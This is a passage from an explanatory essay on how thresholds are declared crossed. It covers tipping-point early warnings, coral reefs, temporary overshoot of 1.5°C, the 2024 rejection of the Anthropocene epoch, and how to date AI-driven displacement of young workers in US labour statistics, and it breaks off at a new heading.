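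To turn such a sign into a date, researchers have to extend the trend in *a* until it reaches 1, which assumes the pressure will keep rising in the same way. Peter and Susanne Ditlevsen did this in 2023 for the Atlantic's overturning circulation, using sea temperatures as a stand-in for its strength, and predicted a collapse between 2025 and 2095. Maya Ben-Yami and colleagues repeated this kind of calculation in 2024 with different datasets and assumptions, and got dates from 2050 to 8065. They concluded that historical data could not give reliable tipping dates even if a tipping point was approaching.

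The variance can also rise for unrelated reasons. If the weather becomes more variable, *σ*² increases even though the system recovers as fast as before, and a change of instruments can also raise the measured variance. Ice sheets are also difficult to assess because they respond over centuries, while satellites have measured them closely for only a few decades.

Reefs are an especially poor fit for this method. *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* predicts that the usual indicators will work badly on reefs because sudden shocks, such as heatwaves, storms and disease, cause most documented shifts. A reef that recovers quickly from small disturbances can still lose most of its coral in one hot summer.

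### Declaring a crossing from a range

Scientists can declare a tipping point crossed before the loss appears only if they have a physical theory of how the change sustains itself. Without one, they know only that a glacier is retreating or a reef is shrinking, and that trend might stop. The theory for Thwaites is specific enough that Hill and Reese could test whether the retreat had become self-sustaining. The theory for coral is strong on how heat kills corals but much weaker on why all reefs should share a threshold.

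Anyone who declares a tipping point crossed has to be willing to do so from a range of estimates, and to decide in advance which part of the range counts. For coral, long-term warming passed the bottom of the range, 1°C, around 2010, passed the central estimate around 2019, and will reach the top around 2030. The range therefore supports three dates spanning twenty years. The 2025 declaration was based on the central estimate and evidence that warming was close to the top of the range, a combination the scientists had not announced beforehand.

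Anyone writing a forecasting question about a tipping point would have to specify which moment counts as crossing it. "Will coral reefs have passed a tipping point by the end of 2026?" resolves to yes if the source is the *Global Tipping Points Report* and probably to no if it is GCRMN's report. A question about whether average coral cover will stay below 10% for ten years would avoid the dispute, but it could resolve to yes only after most of the coral had been gone for a decade.

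## Temporary overshoot of a temperature limit

Global temperature, unlike a reef past its tipping point, could fall again if people removed enough carbon dioxide from the air. Governments that miss the 1.5°C limit can therefore say they have missed it only temporarily. The IPCC defines an overshoot as a rise above a level of warming followed by a return to that level within a stated period, usually by 2100. Anyone who calls the coming crossing of 1.5°C an overshoot in this sense is also predicting that warming will fall back to 1.5°C within that period.

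### Peak, duration and rate of return

In everyday English, overshooting a target means going past it. Rogelj, Pirani and colleagues (2026), in *Practical guidance towards consistent use of overshoot terminology*, advise scientists to keep to that meaning and to say so explicitly when they also mean that temperatures will come back down. Otherwise, a journalist who uses the word in its everyday sense will seem to be saying that they will.

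Three numbers describe an overshoot: its peak, its duration and the rate of return. Reisinger, Fuglestvedt and colleagues (2025), in *Overshoot*, a review of the concept, sketch pathways that come close to 1.7°C around 2050 and fall back to 1.5°C by 2100. If warming crosses 1.5°C in 2030, such an overshoot lasts seventy years. The time from the peak to the return is

(peak − limit) / rate of return,

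so losing 0.2°C in fifty years takes a rate of 0.04°C a decade. The world is now warming about seven times as fast as that.

Anyone describing an overshoot also has to state the limit. Reisinger and colleagues give the example of warming that peaks at 1.8°C and settles just under 1.7°C, which overshoots 1.7°C temporarily but exceeds 1.5°C permanently.

### The IPCC's two overshoot classes

The IPCC sorts modelled emission pathways into classes according to how much warming they would probably cause. Two classes end the century at 1.5°C. The temperature limits below come from the IPCC's 2023 synthesis, and the emission cuts from the IPCC's 2022 report on reducing emissions:

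| | No or limited overshoot (C1) | High overshoot (C2) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of exceeding 1.5°C at some point this century | 67% or less | 67% or more |
| Chance of being at or below 1.5°C in 2100 | More than 50% | More than 50% |
| Median peak above the limit | Up to about 0.1°C | 0.1 to 0.3°C |
| Median cut in greenhouse gases, 2019 to 2030 | 43% | 23% |

The IPCC can describe a pathway as limiting warming to 1.5°C even if it has a 60% chance of exceeding that limit. According to Reisinger and colleagues, the IPCC's 2018 special report made this usage normal because so few of its pathways stayed below 1.5°C throughout.

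In high-overshoot pathways, emissions fall 23% by 2030, less than the 27% in pathways that only keep warming below 2°C, with immediate action. The high-overshoot pathways compensate with a larger cut by 2050, 75% compared with 63%, and then with carbon dioxide removal.

The limited-overshoot class is probably already out of reach. Its pathways assumed that emissions would peak before 2025, and emissions have kept rising.

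### What it takes to lower the temperature

Cutting emissions to zero would roughly stop the warming but wouldn't reverse it. Bringing the temperature back below the limit requires net-negative emissions, meaning that people remove more carbon dioxide from the air each year than they emit. Removal methods include planting forests and burning crops for energy, then burying the carbon dioxide released.

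The amount follows from a simple relation. Warming rises almost in a straight line with all the carbon dioxide ever emitted, by about 0.45°C for every 1,000 billion tonnes. If the relation also holds in reverse, lowering the temperature by 0.1°C takes

0.1 / 0.45 × 1,000 ≈ 220 billion tonnes

of net removal, or about five years of today's emissions. The IPCC's likely range for the slope, 0.27 to 0.63°C, makes this anything from 160 to 370 billion tonnes. Undoing a 0.2°C overshoot in fifty years would need about 9 billion tonnes a year.

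That figure is net, so people would also have to remove whatever they were still emitting. If aviation, cement and farming still produced 5 billion tonnes a year, total removal would have to reach 14 billion. The IPCC's estimates of net removal are of a similar size. It reports a median of 380 billion tonnes in the second half of the century for pathways that follow the pledges governments made before their 2021 climate conference until 2030 and still return to 1.5°C by 2100. Some of the models produced no such pathway.

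According to some studies, cooling may not mirror warming exactly, but Reisinger and colleagues expect any difference to be small. A larger uncertainty is that temperature could drift up or down by as much as 0.3°C in the fifty years after emissions reach net zero. Cutting methane emissions would help lower temperatures because methane breaks down quickly, but it can undo only the warming that methane is causing.

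Even whether net emissions are positive or negative can depend on how they are counted. Governments count some of the carbon that their managed forests absorb naturally as human removal, but climate models don't. *Overconfidence in climate overshoot* (Schleussner, Ganti and colleagues, 2024) puts the difference at roughly 4 to 7 billion tonnes a year. Governments could therefore report net removal of 3 billion tonnes in a year when the world was still warming and, by the models' definition, emitting a net 2 billion.

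### Planning for a worse climate response

The IPCC's limits of 0.1 and 0.3°C are medians, and the climate may respond more strongly than the median. To test how much this matters, Schleussner and colleagues took a pathway that reaches net-zero carbon dioxide in 2060 and, in the median case, peaks close to 1.5°C without net removal. They ran it through 2,237 versions of a simple climate model, each consistent with what the IPCC knows about the climate. For every version above 1.5°C in 2060, they calculated how much net removal would bring warming back to 1.5°C by 2100.

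Many versions needed no removal, but a quarter needed 400 billion tonnes or more, which is at least 10 billion a year for forty years. Schleussner and colleagues conclude that the world should build a "preventive" removal capacity of several hundred billion tonnes in case the climate behaves worse than expected. They think this might be just about possible without unacceptable damage to land and food supplies, if people don't use up the capacity on emissions they could have avoided. High-overshoot pathways would require about that much removal even if the climate behaves as expected, which would leave little in reserve.

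Methods other than planting trees now remove about 2 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. At that rate, cooling the planet by 0.1°C would take 110,000 years. The industry will presumably grow, but anyone who promises a return below the limit is relying on it to grow more than a thousandfold by 2050.

Nobody has ever observed a period of net-negative emissions, so there are no data for checking the cooling that the model simulates. The model may also leave out sudden releases of carbon from thawing ground or burning forests, which would make it even harder to bring the temperature back below the limit.

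### What stays changed after the temperature falls

Sea level keeps rising long after the air has cooled, because ice sheets and the deep ocean respond over centuries. Schleussner and colleagues estimate that each century spent above 1.5°C adds about 40 cm to sea level in 2300, on top of roughly 80 cm that would come without any overshoot, so a seventy-year overshoot would add about 28 cm. Their high-end estimate is about three times the central one. They warn that the added rise may be proportional to the length of the overshoot only for pathways like the ones they studied.

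Bringing the temperature back down after an overshoot would still help a lot. If it fell by 0.03 to 0.04°C a decade instead of staying at its peak, sea level would rise about 40 cm less by 2300.

Regional climates may not follow the global average temperature as it falls after an overshoot. Schleussner and colleagues compared overshoot with steady warming in two detailed climate models. In one, the North Atlantic and nearby parts of Europe cooled temporarily, then warmed as the Atlantic's overturning circulation recovered. In the other, the effect was weaker and the circulation recovered about a century after the peak. The results differ too much to forecast the climate of any one place, but in both models global temperature appears to become a poor guide to local climate after it peaks.

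Lowering the temperature again won't bring back extinct species or people who died in heatwaves, and it can itself cause damage. *Risks to biodiversity from temperature overshoot pathways* warns that forests and energy crops planted to absorb carbon could replace natural grasslands and savannahs, displacing the animals that live there.

Reisinger and colleagues add that the danger to people depends on more than the weather. Deaths from heat could be lower after an overshoot than before it if cities spent the hot decades improving their buildings. Malnutrition could stay higher even after droughts eased, because families had lost their savings and children had grown up underfed. The researchers offer these as illustrations and say that research can't yet support projections. They also make clear that people who argue about overshoot are often making different comparisons, since returning to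 1.5°C is worse than never exceeding it but better than staying at 1.7°C.

### How overshoot became "inevitable"

In 2023, the yearly review *10 New Insights in Climate Science* called overshooting 1.5°C "fast becoming inevitable". By late 2025, official bodies were using similar language. On 4 November, the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American campaign group, published *We're on Track to Overshoot 1.5°C of Global Warming* (Phillips, 2025), which said that missing the target was now inevitable and pointed to recent remarks by the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres.

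Two days later, WMO's *2025 set to be second or third warmest year on record* (2025) quoted its head, Celeste Saulo, as saying that it would be "virtually impossible" to avoid a temporary overshoot in the next few years, but "still entirely possible" to return to 1.5°C by 2100. Guterres asked governments to make the overshoot "as small, as short, and as safe as possible". Rogelj and colleagues, citing the 2025 *Emissions Gap Report* of the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), write that warming is expected to pass 1.5°C within the next decade, if not in the next few years. They also report that the COP30 decision that month was the first UN decision to acknowledge the risk of exceeding the limit, and that it resolved to limit the size and length of any overshoot.

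In January 2026, Copernicus director Carlo Buontempo spoke of managing "the inevitable overshoot" (Insurance Journal, 2026). He may have meant only that the world would pass the limit.

Saulo's first claim is a short-range forecast whose outcome past emissions largely determine, but the second depends on what governments do for the next 75 years and on an industry that barely exists. Because "temporary overshoot" combines the two claims, the second can easily seem more certain than it is.

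### Whether the category helps

Supporters of the overshoot category say it preserves the limit as a target to return to. If the 1.5°C limit lapsed once it was crossed, the next number in the Paris Agreement would be 2°C, and governments could treat warming between the two as permitted. Schleussner and colleagues read the agreement as setting a long-term upper limit, so a government that has helped to exceed it still has a duty to help reverse the warming. Reisinger and colleagues point out that the agreement also calls for a balance between greenhouse gas emissions and removals, which would slowly cool the planet if it lasted. They are unsure how many negotiators knew it would have this effect.

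Critics say the category excuses delay. *Possibility for strong northern hemisphere high-latitude cooling under negative emissions*, a 2022 modelling study, observes that people increasingly discuss overshoot as a way to postpone the costly move away from fossil fuels. Reisinger and colleagues, who do not oppose the concept, write that it lets governments claim to be consistent with 1.5°C while warming is above it. They see a serious risk in having no agreed point at which a return to 1.5°C stops being plausible.

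This second complaint is the stronger one, and a little arithmetic shows why. If temperature can fall by 0.004°C a year, the highest peak that still allows a return by 2100 is

1.5 + 0.004 × (2100 − *y*),

where *y* is the year of the peak. That gives 1.70°C for a peak in 2050 and 1.62°C for one in 2070. Yet if warming crosses 1.5°C in 2030 and continues at today's rate, it will pass the highest allowed peak in about 2039, at roughly 1.74°C. Someone could then declare that the return had failed, about sixty years before the deadline. But a government could reply that future removal will be twice as fast, which raises the allowed peak in 2050 to 1.9°C. It would need about 18 billion tonnes of net removal a year for fifty years, and nobody in 2039 could prove that this won't happen. As long as the assumed rate is free to rise, no peak counts as failure.

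As a partial remedy, Rogelj and colleagues take a 1.5°C overshoot to mean, unless otherwise stated, a peak below 2°C and a return before 2100. They would also stop describing high-overshoot pathways as "limiting" warming to 1.5°C. Schleussner and colleagues prefer to judge pathways by how low the peak is, with temperatures declining gradually afterwards and no fixed target for the return. The peak comes decades before the return, so people could hold a government accountable for it much sooner.

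### Telling a temporary breach from a permanent one

Nobody can observe that a breach is temporary until it has ended. Suppose two worlds both cross 1.5°C in 2030 and reach 1.7°C in 2050, with identical temperatures until then. One then cools by 0.04°C a decade, while the other stays at 1.7°C. In 2060 they are 0.04°C apart, which is about half the normal variation from one year to the next. In 2070 they are 0.08°C apart, but the 20-year mean for that year isn't complete until 2080. The long-term average would therefore take about half a century after the crossing to distinguish the two worlds clearly.

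The date of the return below the limit would be even harder to determine than the date of the crossing. An error of 0.13°C in the level of warming shifts the date by about five years when temperature rises at today's rate, but by more than thirty when it falls by 0.04°C a decade. Comparing two periods within one dataset, as in Annan's bet, would remove the part of that error that comes from the baseline.

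Emissions would give an earlier sign. If net emissions are still well above zero in 2060, the world isn't on its way back below the limit, whatever governments have promised. A few years of net removal would be weaker evidence that it is, since a return needs decades of net removal.

### When "temporary" is a fair description

The term "overshoot" makes most sense for an indicator that can go back down. Global temperature is one, because it appears to rise and fall with total net emissions. Sea level can't go back down on any timescale that matters to a coastal town, so "overshoot" is the wrong word for its rise.

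There also has to be a known means of return, with a rate that people can state and check. For temperature, the physics is reasonably clear, but how much carbon dioxide can be removed is uncertain. Schleussner and colleagues conclude that it would be unwise to build sea walls or plan farming for a cooler future that may not arrive. Even if the return were certain, it would matter mainly to plans covering fifty years or more, but the European Union's adaptation strategy covers thirty.

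Irreversible losses need to be recorded separately, because a temperature of 1.5°C in 2100 doesn't show whether the world spent seventy years above that level. One simple measure is the area between the temperature curve and the limit, in degree-years. *Committed sea-level rise under the Paris Agreement* uses it to compare overshoots of different shapes. An overshoot that rises steadily to 0.2°C above the limit and falls steadily back, over seventy years in total, comes to 7 degree-years. This total never falls, even if the temperature does, but it doesn't include the species and lives lost, which somebody has to count separately.

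## The rejected proposal for an Anthropocene epoch

Geologists vote on when one division of Earth's history ended and the next began, whereas the scientists who declared in 2025 that coral reefs had passed a tipping point did not hold a vote. In March 2024, a panel of geologists rejected a proposal to end the present epoch in 1952 and start a new one, the Anthropocene, named after the human impact on the planet. The proposal's leading opponents agreed that this impact was enormous.

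### How geologists date an epoch

The geological time scale divides Earth's history into units including periods, which contain epochs, which contain ages. The present epoch is officially the Holocene, which began 11,700 years ago, after the last ice age.

Geologists fix the start of a unit of geological time by choosing a single point, called a golden spike, in a sequence of rock, sediment or ice at one place. The point marks a change that researchers can also detect elsewhere, such as a change in the chemistry of the layers. The old unit ends and the new one begins at the same moment everywhere on Earth.

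The present age, the Meghalayan, starts at a layer in an Indian stalagmite that formed about 4,200 years before 1950. In *The Anthropocene is a prospective epoch/series, not a geological event*, Head, Zalasiewicz and colleagues (2022) point out that this boundary falls partway through the construction of a temple staircase in the ancient city of Urkesh, in what is now Syria. Some phases of the work came before the boundary and one came after. Archaeologists use calendar years, so this causes them no problems.

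A new unit needs the approval of four bodies in turn. According to the Subcommission on Quaternary Stratigraphy's *Working Group on the ‘Anthropocene’*, the proposal had to win more than 60% of the vote in a specialist working group, then in the subcommission, which covers the last 2.6 million years, and then in the subcommission's parent body, the International Commission on Stratigraphy (ICS). The executive committee of the International Union of Geological Sciences (IUGS) would then have to ratify it.

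### From Crutzen's suggestion to Crawford Lake

The atmospheric chemist Paul Crutzen proposed the Anthropocene at a scientific meeting in 2000. He first suggested that it began in the late eighteenth century, with the Industrial Revolution. *What should the Anthropocene mean?* (Zalasiewicz, Thomas and colleagues, 2024) recounts that later data pointed to a start in the mid-twentieth century. Population, carbon emissions and the production of plastics, steel and meat all rose steeply after the Second World War, a change that researchers call the Great Acceleration.

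The subcommission set up the Anthropocene Working Group in 2009 to examine the idea. In 2019, 33 of the group's 34 voting members took part in a binding vote. They voted 29 to 4 to propose a formal unit, and by the same margin to start it in the mid-twentieth century. Twelve research teams then studied possible sites on five continents.

The group chose Crawford Lake in Ontario, Canada, where sediment settles in undisturbed layers that researchers can date to the season. It put the boundary between the summer and autumn layers of 1952, where plutonium from hydrogen-bomb tests rises sharply. It also gave the boundary an exact time, 7:15 a.m. local time on 1 November, when the first of those bombs exploded at Enewetak Atoll in the Pacific.

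Plutonium has little to do with most of the changes the epoch was supposed to describe. The group chose it because the fallout reached the whole world almost at once and left a sharp line in the sediment, which two centuries of rising carbon dioxide did not. Jim Clifford, an environmental historian, argues that the search for a golden spike pushed the group towards the nuclear age. He would instead map thousands of sites, from British coalfields and Caribbean sugar plantations to railways and chemical plants, and show how they multiplied over the centuries. This would describe the change better, but it wouldn't give geologists a boundary.

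### The vote of March 2024

The working group submitted its proposal on 31 October 2023. Jan Zalasiewicz, who chaired the subcommission, and Martin Head, one of its two vice-chairs, belonged to the working group, so they stepped aside from running the discussion. The other vice-chair, Liping Zhou, and the secretary, Adele Bertini, ran the discussion and the ballot. They extended the discussion by a month, to the end of January, and opened the voting over the objections of Zalasiewicz and Head.

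IUGS's *The Anthropocene* reports that voting closed on 4 March 2024 with 4 votes in favour, 12 against and 3 abstentions. A version of the statement in Climate & Capitalism's *Top geology body denies appeal, rejects Anthropocene proposal* (2024) adds that three members, including Zalasiewicz and Head, did not vote. Even excluding abstentions, only 25% voted for the proposal, which needed 60% to pass. The Institut Botànic de Barcelona (2024) instead reports two abstentions and 18 members in all, a difference that would not change the result but could affect how a bet on the exact count is settled.

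### The dispute over procedure

Zalasiewicz and Head called the vote "null and void". According to Johnson (2024) in *Scientific Leaders*, their main complaint was that 11 of the 16 voters had been members for more than twelve years and had therefore lost their right to vote. The other five were too few for a valid ballot.

This complaint could have cancelled the vote but could hardly have turned it into an approval. If the sixteen were the people who voted for or against, the other five members split 4 to 1 in favour only if all eleven long-serving members voted against. If even one of the eleven voted in favour, the five split 3 to 2 at best, which is exactly 60% and not enough for approval.

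The other complaints were about fairness. According to Zalasiewicz, the IUGS's own Geoethics Commission had found that the working group faced conflicts of interest, stricter standards than other groups and too little time for comment. The Commission recommended suspending any vote, though it did not examine whether the vote was valid. Head told Eos, an Earth-science magazine, that the working group was not allowed to revise its proposal after the discussion, although groups customarily are. As a result, he said, the proposal left out important new results.

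The IUGS replied that geologists had been discussing the idea for years before the formal proposal, and that the voting members had thought the existing evidence clear enough without more samples. It said Zhou and Bertini had followed the rules, but its statement did not address the twelve-year limit. The ICS executive recognised the vote. Of the 17 subcommission chairs, 15 supported that decision, one abstained and one had a conflict of interest. On 20 March, the IUGS approved the rejection, with no further appeal.

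People on both sides held positions in the chain of approval. Zalasiewicz and Head led the subcommission judging their own group's proposal. Philip Gibbard and Mike Walker, who had published arguments against an epoch, were voting members of the subcommission. Stanley Finney had also published arguments against an epoch, and IUGS (2024) lists him as secretary general, one of the two officers under whose authority it issued the ruling. None of this proves that anyone acted improperly. Few people are experts on such a narrow subject, and many of them had presumably taken a side long before the vote.

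### Objections to a 1952 start

Critics argued that the proposed epoch was much too short. By 2024 it would have lasted 72 years, about 0.6% as long as the Holocene, while other units span thousands or millions of years. The start of the Meghalayan age is uncertain by 30 years either way, a range almost as long as the proposed epoch. Renato de Almeida, a geologist at the University of São Paulo, told Eos that nobody can know what will follow a boundary this recent, and that the Holocene's animals and plants are still here.

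The working group answered that much of the change is already permanent or will last for millennia. Extinct species won't come back, and Zalasiewicz and colleagues write that the Earth is now hotter than at any time in the Holocene. This is good evidence that Holocene conditions have ended, but it doesn't show that an epoch is the right size of unit for whatever comes next. The change might turn out to be large enough to mark the start of a new period, a bigger unit. Geologists normally settle this by looking back over thousands of years, a far longer detection lag than the ten years climate scientists have to wait.

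A second objection was that people had been changing the planet long before 1952, through farming, colonisation and industry. Zalasiewicz and colleagues reply that geologists put a boundary where they can recognise it, and that its causes always come earlier. The official start of the Holocene comes about 8,000 years after the ice-age warming began. They also find problems with earlier starting dates:

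| Proposed start | Marker | Their objection |
|---|---|---|
| About 3,000 years ago | Lead from smelting, in European peat and Greenland ice | No abrupt change worldwide |
| About 1610 | Carbon dioxide dips by 10 parts per million, perhaps because forests regrew after mass deaths in the Americas | Small and brief next to the later rise of 140 |
| Late eighteenth century | Coal burning in Europe | Later data show a clearer change around 1950 |

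Critics also objected that human impact spread at different times in different places, so no single date could represent it. Maize pollen, for example, reached different regions over several centuries as people carried the plant out of the Americas. Zalasiewicz and colleagues use the same example to argue for a mid-twentieth-century marker, because plutonium arrived everywhere at nearly the same time, but the human impact it would mark still spread unevenly.

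Gibbard told Eos that epochs such as the Miocene have a series of distinguishing features, whereas the Anthropocene had only a set of radioactive markers. This seems unfair to the proposal. The working group also cited fly ash from burning fuel, biological markers and a change in nitrogen, all found in the Crawford Lake layers, to support the boundary.

### An event with no start date

In *A practical solution* (2021), Gibbard, Bauer and colleagues suggested calling the Anthropocene a geological event instead of an epoch. Geologists already use "event" for some very long transformations, such as the Great Oxidation Event, when oxygen built up in the atmosphere between 2.4 and 2.1 billion years ago. An event can begin at different times in different places, and it doesn't need a golden spike or a vote.

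In *The Anthropocene Is More Than a Time Interval*, Edgeworth, Bauer and colleagues compare asking when the Anthropocene began to asking when English began. There is a good case for several dates, but there was no exact moment. They accept that the changes since 1950 are dramatic, and treat them as the latest intensification of a much older process. The number of giant dams, for instance, rose quickly from the 1930s, but hundreds of thousands of smaller dams already existed by the early 1900s.

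Head and colleagues object that geologists describing recent Earth history usually use "event" for something that starts abruptly. They add that researchers would differ on the proposed event's timing and extent. On their reading, it goes back at least 50,000 years, to the extinction of large animals, which makes the past seventy years look less exceptional than they were. Edgeworth and colleagues reply that an event is something that happens, not a span of time, so it has no set length.

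Head and colleagues also offer a compromise in which geologists could have both an event and an epoch, with a different name for the event. Historians similarly use both "the Renaissance", which reached different parts of Europe at different times, and "the fifteenth century", which has exact dates.

Treating the Anthropocene as an event describes more accurately how human impact grew, but it is of little use for settling questions that depend on a date. For example, a 1952 boundary means the Anthropocene had not begun by 1800, but people who treat it as an event can disagree about whether it had.

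### What the vote decided

The subcommission voted 12 to 4 against a single proposal that combined a rank, a date, a marker and a site. Members could have opposed it because they wanted an earlier date, a smaller unit or no formal unit, so the count doesn't show which part they objected to. Edgeworth and colleagues, who welcomed the result, stress that the vote did not reject the working group's evidence of human impact. The ICS and the IUGS wrote in their joint ruling that the term would remain "an invaluable descriptor of human impact on the Earth system".

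Many people took the vote to mean more than that. Johnson reports that Naomi Oreskes, a member of the working group, accused the subcommission of "denying the obvious". The University of Vienna's *Statement on the IUGS Anthropocene Decision* expressed concern that leading geological bodies were denying the evidence of human impact. The bodies had explicitly avoided doing so, but a headline that geologists have rejected the Anthropocene is easy to misread.

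The word "Anthropocene" is as common as it was before the rejection. Earth scientists, historians, artists and policymakers all use it, and research centres in South Korea and Sweden have it in their names. Zalasiewicz and colleagues recommend treating the mid-twentieth century as a "quasi-formal" boundary. McCarthy, Head and colleagues again argued in *Would Adding the Anthropocene to the Geologic Time Scale Matter?* (2025) that the evidence supports a new epoch. They did so in a journal article rather than by submitting a new proposal to the subcommission, which now describes the working group as a former one.

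The rejection may not be permanent. Almeida pointed out that the Quaternary, the period that contains the Holocene, became official only in 2009, decades after geologists started using the name.

### A procedure with only two answers

Geologists could either add the Anthropocene to the geological time scale with an exact start date or leave it out. They had no formal way to record what supporters and opponents of the proposal both believed, that people were transforming the planet and that the change was speeding up. The IPCC used graded verdicts, so it could record a partial conclusion about human influence on the climate without naming the year that influence began.

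A 2023 forecasting question about whether the IUGS would approve an Anthropocene epoch by the end of 2024 would have been easy to settle, because the body was well known, the threshold was written down, and the answer was a clear no. But anyone who had used that question to track human impact on the planet would have been badly misled. A body whose job is to set single dates may reject a gradual change that nobody disputes, because the change has no single date.

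## AI and jobs: testing the averaging, baseline and attribution rules

No official body is responsible for announcing that AI has displaced workers, so anyone dating the change has to devise a rule based on labour statistics. In August and September 2026, two teams of economists used such statistics to study young Americans and got results that seem to conflict.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, analysed payroll records from ADP, a company that handles pay for firms with more than 26 million American workers. They followed one set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026, covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month, and sorted occupations into five groups by how susceptible their tasks are to automation by language models. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most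 exposed groups and rose by about 10% in the other three. The gap is

1 − 0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 19%.

Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Firms mostly cut back on hiring young people and did not dismiss more of them.

Fairlie and Wu's *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (2026) uses data from the Current Population Survey, the household survey behind the official US unemployment rate, on people aged 22 to 25 with a bachelor's degree who had left education. Their unemployment rate was 7.3% in summer 2026, compared with 6.3% in 2022 and 7.8% in 2024, according to TechSpot's *The AI job apocalypse hasn't hit recent college grads* (2026). The rate did not rise significantly relative to older graduates or to young people without degrees. Including graduates who wanted a job but weren't searching added nearly two percentage points to the rate, but this broader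 rate showed no significant increase either.

Both results can be right. The exposed occupations had about 57% of the 22-to-25 age group's jobs in November 2022, so the group's total employment changed by roughly

0.57 × (−11%) + 0.43 × 10% ≈ −2%.

If many would-be junior programmers found other work, the payroll gap could grow to 19% while graduate unemployment barely changed. Anyone writing a forecasting question about displacement therefore has to specify whether it means jobs disappearing from certain occupations or people being out of work. The payroll gap measures the first, and it is the better test here because it has clearly changed.

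### How long to average

Averaging works well for global temperature because the trend is steady and the noise is small. The payroll gap has grown steadily so far, by about five percentage points a year. It widened from 15% to 19% between July 2025 and June 2026.

Some of the noise in labour statistics is seasonal. Jacobs reports in *New research from Yale says that AI has not yet disrupted US* that unemployment among graduates aged 20 to 24 rose from 4.4% in April 2025 to 9.3% in August. A new class leaves university every summer, so comparing only those two months would make a seasonal rise look catastrophic. A 12-month average removes this effect because it always includes each calendar month once.

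Slumps and booms are harder to remove because they last for years. During the pandemic, employment of young workers in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed, probably because office jobs were easier to protect. That rise equals about two and a half years of the later decline. A 20-year temperature average includes several El Niños, which partly cancel out, but 20 years of employment data might include only two or three recessions, each affecting different industries.

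An invented threshold shows the cost of waiting. Take an index of young workers' employment in exposed jobs, set to 100 in November 2022. It stood at about 89 in June 2026, having fallen by roughly 3 points a year. Suppose a rule declares displacement when the index reaches 80, and the decline continues at the same rate:

| Rule | When it confirms the crossing | Index by then |
|---|---|---|
| Any single month | June 2029 | 80 |
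| Average of the last 12 months | December 2029 | 78.5 |
| Average of the last 5 years | December 2031 | 72.5 |
| Average of the last 20 years | About 2039 | About 50 |

Suppose instead that AI has no further effect and the index stays at 89 until a recession lowers it by 12 points for eighteen months. The single-month rule immediately gives a false finding of displacement. The 12-month average falls by one point for each month of recession and gives the same false finding when it reaches 80 in the ninth month. The five-year average never falls below 85, so it avoids the false alarm, but under the steady decline it would have registered the real crossing two and a half years late.

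Comparing exposed jobs with less exposed ones gives some of the same protection without the delay. If a recession cut both groups by 12%, the ratio between them would stay the same. A recession that cut office work more than other work would still change the ratio, and the pandemic showed that a shock can change it a lot.

A 20-year window is too long for a cause that changes within months. The typical firm's monthly AI spending per employee has doubled since the end of 2025, according to TechRadar's *New data suggests recent grads aren't being hit by AI effect*. A 20-year window centred on 2026 would start in 2016, six years before ChatGPT, and would rely on forecasts for its second half. Forecasts disagree far more about jobs than about temperature. Jacobs reports that Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, warned in 2025 of US unemployment between 10 and 20% within five years,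 while Goldman Sachs estimated that AI might displace 6 to 7% of workers, probably temporarily.

The averaging rule can therefore be applied to jobs, but with changes. A twelve-month average is long enough to remove seasonal variation, and a comparison between groups is needed to remove the rest.

### Where to start counting

Junior hiring was already falling by November 2022, the obvious baseline because ChatGPT was released that month. The economist David Deming points out in Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* that the relative decline began in early 2022. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues have become less definite about when AI's effects began. In a February 2026 follow-up, they allowed that meaningful effects could have begun anywhere from 2022 to 2024, according to ABC News' *Is AI to blame for hiring woes faced by college graduates?* (2026).

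Their own data show how much the starting point matters. These figures compare young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations with that in the least exposed fifth:

| Starting point | Relative fall by mid-2026 |
|---|---|
| 2018–2019, before the pandemic | About 17 points |
| Mid-2020, the pandemic peak | About 30 points |
| November 2022, ChatGPT's release | About 18 points |

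The pre-pandemic and ChatGPT baselines nearly agree, partly by luck, because the pandemic boom in exposed jobs had ended by late 2022. Graduate unemployment has risen by a full percentage point since the summer of 2022 but fallen by half a point since 2024. Fairlie and Wu compared 2026 with each of the four previous years because economists don't agree on when AI use became widespread, and the pandemic makes earlier years a poor guide.

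A third option is to project the trend employment was following before AI arrived and measure from that. The most exposed occupations lost about 13 points in the roughly 29 months between the 2020 peak and November 2022. Extending that line another 43 months, to June 2026, predicts a further fall of about 19 points, slightly more than occurred, so by this baseline AI has had no effect. But a line drawn from 2018–2019 to late 2022 is nearly flat, so the whole 17-point fall counts as a departure from that trend.

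Brynjolfsson and colleagues have a good argument against the steeper line. If the decline was only the end of a pandemic boom, it should have stopped when exposed jobs returned to their normal position, but it continued for more than three years. However, choosing the flat line requires accepting this account of the boom, and a rule for settling questions shouldn't depend on whether someone accepts it.

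Researchers at Yale and the Brookings Institution instead compared how fast the mix of occupations changed in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release with the same stretch after earlier technologies arrived, and with an ordinary period starting in 2016. Money reports that the recent changes looked no more pronounced. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites two national studies, from Denmark and the United States, that also found no clear link between AI and overall employment. These studies are useful checks on claims of a general jobs crisis, but they could easily miss a change among workers aged 22 to 25, who make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample.

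The way AI use is measured can also change after the baseline is set. In September 2023, 3.7% of American firms told the US Census Bureau that they used AI, according to Employ America's *Don't blame AI for the rise in recent graduate unemployment*. In November 2025, the bureau switched to a broader question, and measured use rose from about 10% to about 18%. Someone who overlooked the switch would conclude that AI use had grown almost fivefold since 2023, although the old question showed less than threefold growth.

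Nobody can now collect firms' 2023 answers to the new question. Multiplying the old figures by 1.8 would make the two series comparable only if the old wording missed the same proportion of AI users every year. A safer rule would count adoption only from November 2025.

The payroll figures have a smaller break. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used to emphasise an estimate adjusted for changes at individual firms, which gave a 13% decline as of July 2025. They now prefer the simpler gap, which gives 15% for the same month. For a bet on "the headline figure", the change of method alone would have made the decline two percentage points larger.

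A fixed baseline still works for AI displacement. Payroll records for the same firms go back to 2018, so the baseline period was measured well, unlike the nineteenth-century period used for temperature. November 2022 can serve as the agreed starting point even if AI's effects began later. A projected trend does not work as a baseline, because it can give almost any answer depending on which years are chosen.

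### Finding a world without AI

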